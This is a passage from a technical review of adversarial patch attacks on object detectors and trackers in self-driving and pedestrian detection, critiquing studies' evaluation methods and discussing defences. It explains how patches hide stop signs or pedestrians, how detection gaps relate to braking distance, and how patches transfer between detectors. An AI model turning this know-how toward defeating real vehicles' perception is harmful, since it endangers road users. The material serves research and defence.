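The first threshold stops occasional false boxes from starting tracks, and the second keeps tracks through occasional misses. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) quotes a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for $H$ and 2 seconds for $R$, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. Other systems use much lower values. Autoware.AI, an open-source program for self-driving cars, starts a track after 3 frames and deletes it after 5 missed frames.

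A tracker that matches boxes only by position can keep following a car when a patch changes its label to "truck", because the box is still in the right place. Hoory and colleagues' more lenient count would include that frame as a successful attack.

### What 90% evasion does to a track

Suppose a patch makes the detector miss an object in 90% of frames, and that each frame is independent of the others. The tracker starts a track after 3 consecutive detections and deletes it after 30 consecutive misses. (These thresholds are only for illustration.) Then

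$$0.1^3=0.001 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{30}\approx 0.04.$$

If a patch evades detection in 90% of frames, independently in each frame, the detector finds the object in three given consecutive frames with a probability of 0.001, so the patch usually keeps a new track from starting. The detector misses the object in 30 given consecutive frames with a probability of about 0.04, so the patch rarely removes an existing track. At 98% evasion, the probability of 30 consecutive misses rises to about 0.55.

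A longer recording gives each of these runs more chances to occur. If an event has probability $p$ in every frame, the average number of frames until it has happened $k$ times in a row is

$$\frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}.$$

At 90% evasion, the tracker deletes the old track after 226 frames on average, or 7.5 seconds at 30 frames per second. It takes 1,110 frames on average, or 37 seconds, for three consecutive detections to occur. A patch may therefore succeed if it has ten seconds to work, but would probably fail if it had only two. The result also depends heavily on the deletion threshold. If five consecutive misses are enough, the probability that the tracker deletes the track over five given frames is 0.59.

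### Misses that come in runs

In real video, a patch's success isn't independent from frame to frame. It tends to work throughout one range of angles or distances and fail throughout another, which can help or hurt the attack.

The next table compares three invented recordings, each 300 frames (10 seconds) long, with the same thresholds of 3 and 30. The last two columns give the number of frames in which the system has a track of the object.

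| When the detector finds the object | Evasion | Track existed before | No track before |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every tenth frame | 90% | 300 | 0 |
| In the last 30 frames | 90% | 57 | 28 |
| In five frames at each of three switches | 95% | 125 | 96 |

In the first recording, the old track survives because the longest gap between detections is only nine frames, but no new track starts. In the second recording, the detector misses the object just as often, but the old track disappears after one second and a new one starts near the end.

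In the third recording, a switched patch hides the object in every frame except the first five after each switch, perhaps because the camera needs that long to adjust to the new colours. Those five detections are enough to start a track, which then continues through nearly 30 misses. The system therefore has a track for about a third of the recording, even though the detector finds the object in only 5% of the frames. If no track existed before, the fixed patch in the first row is better at preventing tracking, even though it hides the object in fewer frames.

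Switching wouldn't cause this problem if the object reappeared for only two frames at each switch, because the tracker wouldn't start a new track and would still delete the old one at the 30-frame threshold.

### Moving a track instead of deleting it

Jia and colleagues were the first to study attacks on the whole chain of detection and tracking. They argued that an attack that only hides an object needs a success rate of more than 98%. The figure comes from 59/60, or 98.3%, because a tracker that deletes a track after 60 consecutive misses will keep it if the attack fails once in every 60 frames. But a 98.3% success rate doesn't make deletion likely, since with independent frames the attack would succeed in all 60 frames of a given run only about 36% of the time.

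They also wrote that no earlier attack had come close to such a rate. That claim is too strong, because Chen and colleagues' altered stop signs had exceeded the rate in their driving test, although a box with a wrong label, such as "person", might still have been enough to maintain a track.

Jia and colleagues' attack avoids the need for the long run of misses. It replaces a car's real box with a false one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough to the predicted position for the tracker to match it, so the tracker adjusts its estimate of the car's speed in the wrong direction. By the time the attack stops, the predicted position has moved too far from the real car to match it. The misdirected track can last another two seconds, and the real car needs 0.2 seconds of detections to get a new track.

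Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 driving clips, hand-picked from 100 random ones, with YOLOv3 as the detector. An attack counted as successful if the car's box no longer matched any existing track afterwards. With three attacked frames, nearly all attacks succeeded, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the car. One attacked frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how the Kalman filter weighed new detections against its own predictions. The attacks were all digital, with new pixel values for every attacked frame, and the team left physical patches to later work.

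A tracker can also make such mistakes when every detection is correct. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) used no patch in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*. In their simulations, one person or car moved close to another so that the tracker gave the first one's identity to the second. This always worked against SORT, a simple tracker with a Kalman filter, and worked in up to 93% of cases against five newer trackers. In real-world trials with simpler movements, the success rate was at most 45%. The weakness is in the prediction step, which assumes that objects keep moving at a constant speed.

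In *PapMOT*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to disrupt matching with a printed patch. The patch lowers the score of the person carrying it and produces a false box of similar size on top of the real one. The tracker may then assign the person's identity to the false box. In digital tests on four video collections, they attacked half of the boxes and measured identity switches as a share of the maximum they considered possible.

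On MOT17, a set of pedestrian street scenes, this share was 79.5% for Long and colleagues' patch against the ByteTrack tracker, compared with 7.4% for the patch of Thys and colleagues. When Long and colleagues removed the part of the loss that shapes the false box, their result fell to 7.2%, but it was still 52.6% when they removed the part that lowers the person's score. So the identity switches came mainly from the false box, and a patch that hides people well may cause few of them. The 79.5% is probably a best case because MOT17 also supplied training pictures. On BDD100K's driving videos, the result was 38.8%.

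The physical evidence is more limited. Long and colleagues printed patches 50 centimetres square. In one of their example videos, the person's identity changes within 30 frames. White, black and photographic boards of the same size didn't change it, so covering part of the body wasn't enough to cause the change. The printed patches worked from about 0.8 to 4.1 metres away, mostly within 15 degrees of head-on. A camera moving around the person would soon be outside that range of angles.

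### Trackers that carry object queries forward

Some recent trackers have no separate matching step. They represent each object with a query, a list of numbers that describes its appearance and movement, and update all the queries with every new frame. A disturbance in one frame can therefore affect later frames through the queries, even after the picture has returned to normal.

Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, attacked five trackers of this kind in two ways. Query flooding creates false objects that use up the tracker's limited queries. Memory corruption changes the queries of real objects so they no longer resemble those from the previous frame. Both attacks change pixels slightly across the whole image, so they aren't patches.

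The table gives results for MOT20, a set of videos of dense crowds. The score is HOTA, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the geometric mean of two accuracies, one for finding objects and one for keeping their identities consistent. Daedalus is an older attack that floods a detector with false boxes.

| Tracker | No attack | Daedalus | Query flooding | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
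| MOTR | 55 | 42 | 43 | 40 |
| MOTRv2 | 60 | 29 | 30 | 57 |
| MeMOTR | 70 | 63 | 58 | 38 |
| Samba | 62 | 60 | 47 | 55 |
| CO-MOT | 64 | 33 | 33 | 49 |

The strongest attacks lower the score by about 30 points on three of the five trackers. But on MOTRv2 and CO-MOT, Daedalus does as well as the new methods. The new methods are clearly better only on MeMOTR and Samba, the two trackers with an additional long-term memory.

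Bouzidi and colleagues attacked a single frame of a video, and MeMOTR lost every track in the next frame. It didn't start new tracks until about 15 frames after the attack. Someone who counted missed frames in the detector's output would record one attacked frame and overlook the half-second or so that followed. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated interference with the camera's sensor, which lowered the score by 5 to 19 points on MOT20, but they didn't test it on a real camera.

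In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) returned to trackers with a separate detector. They combined YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with four trackers and drove through seven maps in the CARLA simulator for 300 frames each. Their attack also changes the whole image, to produce as many small false boxes as possible. HOTA fell from 53–56 to 15–17 with YOLOv3 and to 25–27 with YOLOv4. With the same detector, the four trackers scored within about two points of each other under attack, so the choice of detector mattered more than that of tracker.

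Their most striking figure is a tracking accuracy of −773%. This measure, MOTA, is 100% minus the ratio of errors (misses, false boxes and identity switches) to real objects, so −773% means almost nine errors for every real object. Most of them were false boxes. The score is a very poor measure of how well the attack hides objects, since a tracker that found nothing would score 0%.

### Stop signs and braking distance

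For a car, what matters is whether it detects an object in time to react. A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 6 m/s², which is hard braking, that is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. If the car already has a track of a stop sign when it reaches this point, it can still stop. Hiding the sign afterwards makes no difference unless the car drops the track and stops braking.

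Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published stop-sign attacks make a car run the sign. They printed signs from three earlier methods, including those of Eykholt and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues, and filmed them from a traffic lane at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range, then used these rates to simulate driving at 25, 30 and 35 mph with a tracker, a route planner and brakes.

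None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run the sign, although one had a success rate of 71.2%. To show why, the next table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, by distance, for two of the combinations.

| Distance | YOLOv2, clean sign | YOLOv2, altered sign | YOLOv5, clean sign | YOLOv5, altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 42% | 0% | 9% |
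| 5–10 m | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 29% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 15–20 m | 69% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 11% | 52% |
| 30–35 m | 100% | 100% | 48% | 96% |
| 35–40 m | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average** | **66%** | **71%** | **26%** | **41%** |

The 71% for YOLOv2 is weak evidence for the attack because the detector missed even the clean sign in 66% of frames. It never detected the clean sign from more than 20 metres away, so any attack would count as a success at that range. YOLOv5 is a better test because it detects the clean sign more often, and at long range it missed the altered sign more often than the clean one. Within 20 metres, though, it detected the altered sign in nearly every frame, which leaves a car at 30 mph about five metres to start tracking the sign before it has to brake.

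The simulation dropped detections at random within each distance range, so it treated neighbouring frames as independent. Real misses probably come in longer runs, which would make it easier to delete a track. Assuming independence can't have changed the results much for YOLOv5, because it missed hardly any frames between 5 and 20 metres.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then trained new patterns for the distances that decide whether the car stops, from the braking distance out to where the detector first finds a clean sign. At speeds where the car stopped for clean signs, it now ran the altered sign in about 70% of runs on average, up from zero. With YOLOv5, the share was 100% at 35 mph and 80% at 30 mph, but only 10% at 25 mph, where the car can get much closer before braking. The success rate per frame rose only from 41% to 62%. This moderate rise had a large effect on whether the car stopped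 because most of the additional misses were between 15 and 25 metres.

In the same simulator, an earlier attack, the T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues, already led to a collision with the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. A version trained for the critical distances reached 82%. The patterns were digital, and the comparison doesn't include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of the collisions could have happened without any pattern.

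Such tests are called closed-loop because the car's reaction changes what its camera records next. *AD$^2$* (2026) describes them as still rare in research on attacks against self-driving cars, and reports that disturbing only some frames was enough to make driving much worse in CARLA. *Beyond Crash* (2026), also in simulation, aimed to divert a car rather than hide an object, and its patches, which changed over time, sent the car to a different destination on 34 of 39 routes.

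### Cars that remember signs

Researchers can inspect the trackers used in simulators, but car manufacturers keep theirs secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test on four car models from large brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They used the same three methods as the 2023 study and trained each against two research detectors, because they had no access to the cars' software. They drove each car past stop signs or 25 mph speed limit signs on the roof of a car park, three times for every combination.

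In 28 of 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car model, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original studies reported for transfer between research detectors. The cars drove in sunshine at only 5 mph, which gave them more time to detect the signs than they would have in normal traffic.

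The researchers also found that some cars keep a sign in memory for much longer than an ordinary tracker would. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models still reacted to the sign in every run. These cars apparently store the sign's position and delete it only after passing that place.

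This kind of memory makes hiding a sign much harder. Suppose a car approaches through $n$ stretches of road, has one chance to store the sign in each, and the attack succeeds in stretch $i$ with probability $f_i$. If the stretches are independent, the probabilities of hiding a real sign and of creating a false one are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{false}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i).$$

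With five stretches and a 50% chance in each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and creating a false sign 97% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues also account for the car's speed and the time it needs to store a sign. By their measure, the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' method against YOLOv2 drops from 56.8% to 6.6%. For Zhao and colleagues' method, the success rate for hiding drops from 87.1% to 45.1%. Creating a false sign reaches 87.6%, although in single frames it worked only about a third as often as hiding.

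These products probably underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed. The stretches aren't independent if an attack works throughout one drive and fails throughout the next, perhaps because the light has changed. An attack that hid the sign completely on half of all drives would have a success rate of 50%, but the formula with five stretches would give 3%.

Memory also doesn't explain the results with the real cars very well. The attacks fooled only one model, which was one of the three with a long memory, and all six attacks failed against the model without one. The patterns may not have transferred to the cars' detectors. Wang, Xie and colleagues present memory as one possible major factor, but their experiment can't separate it from poor transfer.

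The car's memory would still be a serious problem for a switched patch meant to hide a sign. A one-second display was enough for three of the cars to remember a sign, and shorter displays might have been too. If a late switch exposed the sign for that long, hiding it perfectly for the rest of the approach would achieve nothing. This applies to signs because they don't move. A car can't store the position of a pedestrian or another vehicle in the same way, since either may have moved.

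### Which timing measures to report

Studies should report the success rate together with the longest gap, meaning the longest time in seconds that the detector continuously misses the object. Readers can compare this gap with any tracker's deletion threshold. In the 2025 test with a phone in a slowly approaching car, for example, the detector missed the pedestrian for more than two seconds, longer than the 60-frame threshold that Jia and colleagues assumed. Zhu and colleagues' best run of 150 frames is close to this measure, but studies should give the longest gap for every recording.

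The time to first detection measures how long the attack kept the object from being detected. It should start when the detector would first find the same object without a patch, since otherwise it includes time when the object is too far away to be detected even without one. Because trackers ignore isolated detections, the time until the first three or six consecutive detections is also useful.

For an approaching camera, the distance at detection is the most informative of these measures. If a car at 30 mph first detects a sign 25 metres away and needs 15 metres to stop, it has 10 metres, or about three quarters of a second, to start a track and begin braking. If it first detects the sign at 12 metres, it cannot stop in time, whatever the success rate was. With a switched patch, a study should also report when each switch happened, so readers can check whether the detections cluster around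 the switches.

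## Transfer to other detectors and scenes

A patch that hides an object from one detector for two seconds may fail to hide it from another in any frame. Manufacturers rarely publish the detectors in their cars and cameras, so an attacker usually has to train the patch on a different model, called the surrogate. The patch then has to work on a detector, and often in a street, that was not used in training.

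### Why a patch fits one detector better than another

Each training step changes the patch's pixels in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss $L_A$ fastest. For a small step of size $\eta$, the loss $L_B$ of another detector changes by about

$$\Delta L_B\approx-\eta\,\lVert\nabla L_A\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L_B\rVert\cos\varphi.$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how strongly each pixel of the patch affects a loss, and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If $\varphi$ is zero, the step lowers $L_B$ as much as any step of that length could. At 80 degrees, the step achieves 17% of that reduction, and beyond 90 degrees it makes the object easier for the second detector to find.

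Several differences between detectors can increase this angle. Networks with different structures or training data learn different features, so a patch may exploit a texture that matters to only one of them. Detectors also assign boxes differently, so a patch that suppresses YOLO's candidates near the object's centre may leave regions that Faster R-CNN can still use. Finally, detectors resize frames to different input sizes, so a patch 40 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame shrinks to about 13 pixels when the frame is resized to 640 pixels wide, and to about 9 at 416.

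*AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors mounted on infrastructure, found that transfer depends strongly on the detector. A patch trained on YOLOv5 succeeded in 87% of cases against YOLOv2. Patches trained on YOLO models succeeded in only 4% to 30% of cases against Faster R-CNN, and in 16% to 62% against D-DETR, a transformer detector. Patches trained on D-DETR succeeded in about 74% of cases against YOLO. The angle in the formula is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry by itself. The YOLO models may be easier to fool.

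### Training against several detectors

The most direct remedy is to train one patch against several surrogates at once, called an ensemble. Training minimises $\sum_m \alpha_m L_m(p)$, where $L_m$ is the loss on detector $m$ and $\alpha_m$ is that detector's weight. A pattern that exploits a weakness of only one detector then lowers only one term of the sum.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this approach in a method called AdvAD. They trained the patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then pasted it onto objects in COCO photographs. They tested it on those two detectors and on SSD, an older model that processes the image in a single pass. The table gives average precision.

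| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 54 | 46 | 52 |
| Thys and colleagues' method, trained on YOLOv5 | 25 | 34 | 37 |
| AdvAD, trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 24 | 29 | 32 |
| AdvAD, trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28 | 28 | 29 |
| AdvAD, trained on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33 | 34 | 21 |

SSD is the only tested detector that was not used to train the main version of AdvAD. That version lowered SSD's score by 20 points compared with a white patch, while the older method, which used one surrogate, lowered it by 15. The ensemble may not account for the whole 5-point difference, because the methods differ in other ways and training runs seem to vary by about as much. The patch trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD worked better against YOLOv5 than the one trained on YOLOv5 and SSD, although YOLOv5 should be easier to fool when it is used in training.

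AdvAD also adjusts the weights $\alpha_m$ during training, reducing each in proportion to that detector's loss. Suppose two detectors start with equal weights and have losses of 0.8 and 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, their weights become 0.42 and 0.48, or 47% and 53% of the total. This stops the detector with the larger loss from dominating, but it also gives less weight to the detector the patch fools least. When Zhu, Zhou and colleagues removed the adjustment, the scores rose by at most 0.4 points, so the adjustment makes little difference.

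### Regularisation and shared features

A patch can also transfer badly because it relies on a few details that only the surrogate is sensitive to. Regularisation discourages this reliance. Cutout, for example, blanks a random square of the patch during training, so the rest has to work without it. T-SEA, a method from 2023, combines cutout with varied training images and random changes to the surrogate network, which let a single model stand in for a group of slightly different ones.

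The gains from regularisation in AdvAD were uneven. Removing cutout raised SSD's score by one point. Removing the total variation term, which encourages smoothness, raised Faster R-CNN's score by 8.5 points but slightly lowered SSD's. Smoothness therefore helped the attack against Faster R-CNN, which was used in training, but not against the unseen SSD.

Other methods attack the features inside the network instead of its final scores, in the hope that different detectors compute similar features, such as edges and outlines. *AdvDyn* does this with its infrared patch and presents the results as evidence of transfer, but they still varied a great deal between detectors. The surrogate was probably YOLOv5, since the other digital tests use it.

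| Detector | Average precision, no patch | Average precision, with patch | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 92 | 16 | 85.83% |
| SSD | 92 | 22 | 82.02% |
| YOLOv5 | 99 | 38 | 81.18% |
| YOLOv3 variant | 95 | 37 | 78.59% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94 | 14 | 59.57% |
| DETR | 98 | 45 | 49.54% |
| YOLOv8 | 94 | 77 | 23.95% |

A detector's family doesn't predict transfer well here. The patch worked much better against SSD than against YOLOv8. *AdvDyn* attributes YOLOv8's resistance to its feature pyramid, which combines features computed at several scales, but RetinaNet also has one and was the easiest to fool.

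The two measures also rank the detectors differently. Under attack, Faster R-CNN still found about 40% of the people but had the lowest average precision, probably because false or badly placed boxes also lower that score.

### P3A and a stricter definition of success

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues argue that this difference matters for safety. Patches often break one large box around a pedestrian into smaller ones, for example around the head. Under the usual measures, a pedestrian counts as missed if no box overlaps the true one by at least half, but a car would probably still brake for a box around the head.

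They count a picture as a success only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box at all. This is stricter about boxes but more lenient about crowds. If a patch hides each of $n$ people independently with probability $q$, it succeeds in

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

of the pictures. With $q$ = 20% and five people, that is 67%.

Their method, P3A, needs only one surrogate and the Inria photographs. It adds two things to T-SEA's regularisation. First, the loss multiplies objectness, the "person" probability and the overlap with the true box, so training focuses on suppressing well-placed boxes. Second, the program pads half of the training pictures to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, so that people take up a smaller share of the picture, as they do in driving footage.

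For the comparison below, Cao and colleagues trained every patch on YOLOv2 and averaged the results over eight image datasets, seven of them from driving. The percentages use their stricter definition.

| Unseen detector | Random patch | Thys and colleagues | T-SEA | P3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 17% | 27% | 36% | 50% |
| YOLOv4 | 18% | 19% | 23% | 31% |
| YOLOv5 | 22% | 25% | 32% | 36% |
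| Faster R-CNN | 23% | 32% | 26% | 47% |
| SSD | 18% | 22% | 35% | 50% |
| Average of all seven | 20% | 26% | 35% | 46% |

The random patch, which is not optimised, is essential for judging P3A's average of 46%. P3A beats it by about 25 points on average but by only 14 on YOLOv5. The Faster R-CNN row also supports the argument about misleading measures. T-SEA lowered that detector's average precision to 53, compared with 83 for the random patch, but raised the share of successful pictures by only 3 points.

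P3A also had some effect on newer detectors. Depending on the surrogate, it succeeded in 34% to 46% of pictures against RT-DETRv2, 35% to 43% against YOLOv8 and 39% to 52% against YOLO11. Cao and colleagues don't report results for a random patch on these three models. If a random patch would have succeeded in about 20% of pictures, as it did on the older detectors, roughly half of P3A's successes came from its pattern.

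P3A also produced the patch for a driving test in which a car started 20 metres from a pedestrian and approached at about 7 km/h. The pedestrian stood still, facing the car, and a blank sheet of paper served as the control. The longest time without a detection was 69 frames (2.3 seconds) with the P3A patch, compared with 0.4 seconds for the method of Thys and colleagues and 0.3 seconds for T-SEA.

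But a gap of 2.3 seconds at 7 km/h covers only about 4.5 metres. A car at 30 mph would cover that distance in a third of a second, and would already have passed the point where it had to brake. The test also used only one road. Cao and colleagues list all their detectors for the physical test, but describe the long gap only for YOLOv4-tiny. They also don't state which surrogate they used for the printed patch. So it's unclear whether the gap is typical, or whether it involved transfer at all.

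### Pedestrian patches and newer YOLO models

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack several parts of the detector at once. One loss term lowers the "person" scores, another reduces the overlap between predicted and true boxes, and a third changes the overlap between candidate boxes to disrupt non-maximum suppression.

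They tested every combination of eight surrogates and eight targets, but their table and text differ on which axis shows the target. The text's version is more plausible, because under the table's version a patch trained on YOLOv2 would lower Faster R-CNN's average precision from 100 to 1, while one trained on Faster R-CNN itself would lower it only to 28. Under the text's version, the YOLOv2 patch lowered average precision from 100 to 5 on YOLOv5, 12 on YOLOv8, 16 on YOLOv9 and 44 on Faster R-CNN. These drops are large, but the tables include no plain or random patch for comparison.

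In the physical tests, Yan and colleagues used a patch 24 centimetres square at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees, with 20 trials for each combination. These distances might suit a camera at a door, but a car at 30 mph covers the metre between the nearest and farthest positions in less than a tenth of a second.

Digital tests also cover other recent YOLO models. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tested transfer to 21 models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, with clean and greyscale baselines. In some training schedules, patches became less effective on these ordinary models when the surrogates had been hardened for more rounds, possibly because hardening makes a network's internal features less like an ordinary network's. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports an average relative drop in precision of about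 37% compared with reference patterns, across several YOLO architectures.

None of these figures comes from an open-vocabulary detector, which detects objects described in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Such a detector compares image features with text features, so a patch would have to disrupt that comparison. Results on ordinary YOLO models are weak evidence of whether a patch would do this.

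### How tests exaggerate a patch's effect

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches that were not optimised for detectors, with and without natural noise added to the pictures. Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 37 to 34 with the patch alone and to 21 with patch and noise together. There was no test of noise alone, so we can't tell whether the patch contributed much to the drop to 21.

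The choice of control also affects how important the patch's pattern appears. In *AdvDyn*'s infrared pictures, a random patch hid only 5% of people from YOLOv5, while the optimised patch beat a plain black square of the same size by 41%. If that means percentage points, the square alone hid roughly 40% to 50% of people, presumably because it covered much of the body's heat. Using the random patch as the control therefore overstates the pattern's importance.

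Digital pasting can introduce errors in either direction. When *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* placed cut-out people in front of new backgrounds, the detector found those wearing the reference patterns more easily, probably because cutting left a hard edge that a real person doesn't have. A pasted patch can also look clearer than a printed one would.

Selecting the best result adds further bias, as in Hoory and colleagues' garage experiment. Transfer experiments offer even more results to choose from, because each surrogate, target and training run adds another. Twenty drives along the same road don't solve the problem either, since they share the same background and similar light.

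### AdvScene: one patch from thousands of views

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) presents a method for measuring which viewpoints a fixed patch works from. Yuan and Zhang photograph a real scene from many sides, build a Gaussian splat model from the photos, and optimise a patch for a single view. They then attach the patch to the object's surface in the model and render it from other viewpoints.

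Attaching the patch is difficult because only one view shows it. The program changes the colour and opacity of existing splats but not their positions, and adds new splats on a flat surface fitted to the front of the object. It limits how far the new splats can move, so that the patch doesn't float in front of the object or spill onto the background.

For every scene, the program varies nine quantities:

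- the camera's rotation in three directions;
- its horizontal angle, vertical angle and distance relative to the object;
- the zoom, and the horizontal and vertical shift of the image.

It tests 91 values of each with three variants of image noise, which makes 2,457 renderings. The set of conditions in which the attack succeeds is the patch's "operational envelope". For attacks that hide an object, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failures that occur without a patch:

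$$\text{attack gain}=\text{missed with patch}-\text{missed without patch}.$$

If a detector misses a sign in 70% of distant views with a patch and in 50% without one, the patch raises the miss rate by 20 percentage points. Subtracting the miss rate without the patch corrects for the problem with the stop-sign tests in which the detector often missed the clean sign too.

Yuan and Zhang checked the renderings by printing patches for seven objects, including three traffic signs and a laptop, and taking about 305 pictures per scene. They rendered the same views and made another version by pasting the patch onto the picture with the correct geometric distortion. The table shows how often each version made an image classifier output the attack's target label.

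| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
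| All | All | 45% | 52% | 46% |

At close range and steep angles, pasting predicted a 60% success rate for a patch that almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement with the printed patches for AdvScene and 93.5% for pasting, but these figures compare only the overall averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. The average error across the eight rows is more informative, at 6 percentage points for AdvScene and 19 for pasting.

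Beyond three metres, however, AdvScene overestimated the success rate by 15 to 17 points and was less accurate than pasting. Yuan and Zhang therefore focus their main analysis on shorter distances. The check also used a classifier and a specific target label, so it doesn't show how accurately AdvScene predicts a detector's misses.

The main tests covered 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, recorded by Waymo's cars. Patches worked best near the view used in training and became less effective as the angle, distance or position in the image changed. Rotating the camera around its line of sight had little effect, because it leaves the patch's shape and size almost unchanged. YOLOv8 and the transformer detector RT-DETR had different weak regions in the same scenes, so a patch that transfers between detectors from one view may not transfer from another.

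In the driving scenes, the results often differed between the two directions of camera movement. A sign stands at one side of the road, so moving the camera in only one of those directions makes it look more slanted. These results need some caution because a car's camera is usually more than three metres from a roadside sign, outside the range where the renderings matched the photographs well.

Yuan and Zhang also compared training methods. Patches trained without expectation over transformation (EOT) had almost no effect away from the original view. Random geometric changes gave most of the improvement, while blur, noise and camera effects alone gave almost none. The non-printability term made little difference, which isn't surprising because the renderings use the digital patch without printing it.

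### Many places or many views

*REAP* (2022) digitally inserts patches on traffic signs in real driving photographs, adjusting them to each sign's geometry and lighting. The attacker has five pictures from the benchmark and makes one patch for each type of sign, which is then tested on other signs of that type. With two stickers, each about 25 by 51 centimetres, Faster R-CNN missed 50% of the signs, the single-pass detector YOLOF 73%, and the transformer detector DINO 63%.

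*REAP* therefore tests whether a patch transfers to many places, whereas AdvScene tests many views of each place. Testing a patch against a moving camera requires both. A patch that hides half the signs in separate photographs might hide every sign half the time, or half the signs all the time. *REAP* can't distinguish the two because it doesn't follow a camera past each sign. AdvScene could, but its large tests vary one quantity at a time, while distance, angle and position in the image all change together as a real camera approaches. Neither benchmark is a substitute for testing printed patches.

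### What a sound test would contain

A test with a moving camera should include runs with the adversarial patch, a plain patch, an unoptimised pattern and no patch. The patches and the pattern should have the same size and position, and the camera should follow the same path in each run. If the adversarial patch is on a screen, the controls should appear on that screen at a similar brightness. The paths should begin where the detector first finds the unpatched object and include both approaching and passing it.

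Researchers should repeat the test in several places and lighting conditions, and treat each recording as one observation. If the success rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between recordings, ten recordings per patch give a standard error of about 6 points for each patch's average and about 9 points for the difference between two patches, however many frames each recording contains. Filming both patches on every route reduces the error in the comparison, because variation between routes largely cancels out.

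Each method also needs several training runs. Researchers should choose patches and settings on recordings separate from the test recordings, then report every result on the test recordings. To measure transfer, they should include recent target detectors from families not used in training. Results by distance and angle, along with the timing measures for tracking, would show what contributes to an average.

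A comparison of switched and fixed patches should also use the same screen, loss and total training effort for both. The fixed patches should include a general patch and each switched pattern shown alone for the whole recording, since one of these patterns may beat the general patch. Another run should show the switched patterns at the wrong viewpoints. If that works equally well, the benefit of switching doesn't come from matching the pattern to the viewpoint.

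## Defences and what switching does to them

Most of the detectors in these experiments had no protection against patches. Researchers have since built defences that paint over the patch, train the detector to resist it, guarantee some detections whatever the patch shows, or compare several frames and cameras. A defence needs testing for how well it stops ordinary attacks and how much it worsens detection on clean pictures. It also needs testing against adaptive attacks, which optimise the patch against the detector and the defence together. Many defences that work well against ordinary patches lose most of their effect against adaptive attacks.

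### Painting over the patch

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) puts a small network, the segmenter, in front of the detector. The segmenter marks every pixel it classifies as part of a patch, and the program paints those pixels black before passing the picture on. Blacking out an opaque patch hides nothing that the patch wasn't already hiding, and it stops the pattern from disturbing boxes elsewhere in the picture.

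The segmenter could itself be fooled, so during training the program keeps computing new patches that the segmenter overlooks and trains it on them. A second step, shape completion, fills in gaps. It assumes that the patch is a square of one of several sizes, and blacks out every such square that nearly matches the marked pixels. If $M$ is the true patch area and $\hat M$ the marked area, the completed mask covers the whole patch whenever

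$$\frac{\text{pixels on which } \hat M \text{ and } M \text{ differ}}{\text{pixels in } M}\le\gamma .$$

With a tolerance $\gamma$ of 0.3, for example, the segmenter can get 3,000 pixels wrong on a patch of 100 by 100 pixels. Only tests can show whether it stays within that limit.

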